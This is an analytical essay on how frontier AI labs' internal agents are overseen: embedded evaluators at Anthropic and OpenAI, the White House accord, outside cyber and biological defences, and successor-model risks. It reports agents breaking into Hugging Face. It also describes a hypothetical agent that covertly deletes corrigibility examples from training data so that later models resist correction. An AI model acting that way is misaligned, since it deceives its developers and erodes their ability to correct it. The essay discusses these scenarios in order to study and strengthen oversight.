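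OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators a month later, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilots. Their terms differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Access or duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto, narrow redactions |
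| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Selected records and versions of the model | Not comparable on the terms announced |
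| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Researchers placed at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that her team had ignored an alert, for example, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

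Employees may also hesitate to speak. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. A CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but an employee deciding how frank to be with an outside evaluator will probably think about the firings.

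Both companies also choose their own evaluators and may not invite back one that displeases them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that somebody also has to pay for the work. Even METR's team at Anthropic can only report its findings, and can't revoke an agent's credential or stop a training run. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or a similar body, and later to a government, but at present the company that grants power to an AI system also decides whether to take it back.

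The White House accord of September adds some pressure but doesn't change who decides. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, they are to hire an external auditor and announce a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

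OpenAI itself has argued for something stricter in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would become a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation. The proposal would force a company to think about the risk before each run, but it would be a considerably stronger barrier if someone outside the company could reject the argument.

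### Defences outside the developer

If an agent gets past its developer, it still has to overcome other people's defenses to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put much of their hope in this resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it.

They developed the idea in May 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view that AI will affect jobs slowly but thought its risks called for extraordinary government action. They answer that their forecast about jobs depends on how slowly organisations adopt technology, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They admit that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything.

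Although the essay is about misuse, this admission also matters for internal systems, because a misaligned agent doesn't have to wait for adoption either. The agents got into Hugging Face even though the company had never bought OpenAI's research model, trained its staff to use it or redesigned its work around it. The decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take to spread through the economy therefore offer little protection against an agent that breaks into other people's computers, and the protection has to come from those computers' own defenses.

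Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about this in the long run. When the internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, people responded by paying researchers to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and distributing repairs faster, rather than by restricting computers. Automatic tools became far better than unaided humans at finding flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

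Much of this carries over to misalignment. A secured server keeps out an AI agent whether a criminal directs it or it acts on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about biological weapons, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether a terrorist or an AI system placed it.

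The argument that defenders can match attackers because both have the same software applies less well to an unreleased model, which most defenders don't have. If that model is six months ahead of public ones, a hospital can't use an equally capable model to search for the flaws the unreleased one might exploit. Anthropic tried to narrow this gap by giving Mythos Preview to cybersecurity partners before anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor call that project important but insufficient, and they worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that can barely defend themselves now.

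OpenAI's September exercise illustrates both the benefit and the problem. Its agents discovered that attackers could use a flaw in Brotli, a common program for compressing data, to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anybody knew it was dangerous, but they hadn't released a new version, so for months hardly anyone had the fix. They released updated versions after OpenAI reported the flaw, but a misaligned agent that found it first would have had no reason to report it.

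Resilience also depends on how well defences hold up against repeated attempts. Suppose an attack must pass five independent defences, each of which stops 80% of attempts. About one attempt in 3,000 gets through, so ten thousand attempts would produce about three successes on average. Agents can easily make that many attempts if failure has no consequences. But when an attack requires dangerous materials, ten thousand suspicious orders for them would be hard to miss. This is a reason to think that the physical steps at the end of a biological attack protect people better than another layer of software would.

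Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments haven't invested much in resilience. They say this is because resilience needs many agencies and industries to cooperate, which the American government is bad at arranging. Restricting AI companies looks easier because the president can do it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose relying on such restrictions, partly because they depend on a single chokepoint. Once capable models become widely available, the restrictions have failed and society has no second defence.

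That is a strong objection to controlling who can obtain a released model, but it is weaker for a model that exists only on its developer's machines, where there is a single chokepoint and the developer already controls it. Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention more extraordinary if it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A law requiring developers to contain their internal agents would follow a series of actual break-ins, burden the company that runs the agents, and go through a legislature, so they could support it without giving up anything in the essay.

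### Influence over later models

All these barriers limit the harm done by the system now running, but a system could also do harm through its successors. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues describe a loss of control that begins when a company applies a misaligned system to its own AI research, and that doesn't require the system to leave the company.

Suppose an agent preparing training data for the next model removes examples in which an AI system accepts correction from people. Each deletion looks like ordinary data cleaning. In March the company replaces the agent and cancels its credentials. In April the company finishes training the new model, which is somewhat less willing to accept correction and considerably better at research. The company then assigns it to prepare the next set of data. Canceling the first agent's credentials came too late, because its influence was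 already in the new model's weights. The company could retrain the model from clean data, but only if it knew that something was wrong.

Modest internal power could most plausibly grow into something much larger if an agent influenced the models that came after it. This would be difficult, because the agent would have to predict how its changes affect a model nobody has built yet, and other teams would test the result. If its influence had a 50% chance of surviving each new model, it would have about a 3% chance of surviving five. The chance at each step would be much higher if the same agent, or copies of it, also wrote the training code and the tests. At 90% per model, the chance of surviving five would be 59%. A company can therefore reduce the danger fairly easily by giving these jobs to different systems and keeping people involved in at least one of them.

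Stix and colleagues' scenario is more alarming if the time between new models also shrinks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main bottlenecks are external, so self-improving AI systems would still face them. A better model can propose a drug in a minute, but the trial has to last until patients get better or worse. It can design an experiment on AI models, but running the experiment requires chips that other companies have to manufacture.

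The strength of this reply depends on how much of AI research consists of waiting for things that AI can't speed up. By Amdahl's law, if the share is half, even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. If it is a tenth, the limit is a factor of ten, and ten years of progress could happen in one. Regulators, evaluators and hospital security staff would then have a tenth of the time they expected, despite the external bottleneck.

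The bottlenecks also hold back some abilities more than others. A model can't learn much about treating patients without patients, but it can practise hacking, programming and AI research almost entirely on computers, and a computer can score many of the results. These abilities would help it most against its developer's controls. The May essay's admission about attackers applies here too, since a model that has become good at hacking can use that ability without anyone adopting the model. So the external bottlenecks are a better argument against sudden economic transformation than against a sudden increase in what an internal system could do to its surroundings, although the physical world would still limit what it did next.

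Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if companies achieve recursive self-improvement. In late 2025, *Asterisk* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team. The two groups still disagreed about how likely rapid self-improvement was, but they agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company, or anything remotely like one, would be bad, and that governments should watch for it. They also agreed that AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems.

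Both sides could sign the statement without changing their forecasts, because someone who thinks a secret intelligence explosion is unlikely can still want somebody to watch for it. California's quarterly summaries provide some of that monitoring, but they could miss a burst of research that lasted ten weeks. The agreement about critical systems is more demanding. It seems reasonable to count the software that trains the next model as a critical system. Some developers already let AI do much of the work on that software, and the statement's signatories would presumably want a person to keep the final decision.
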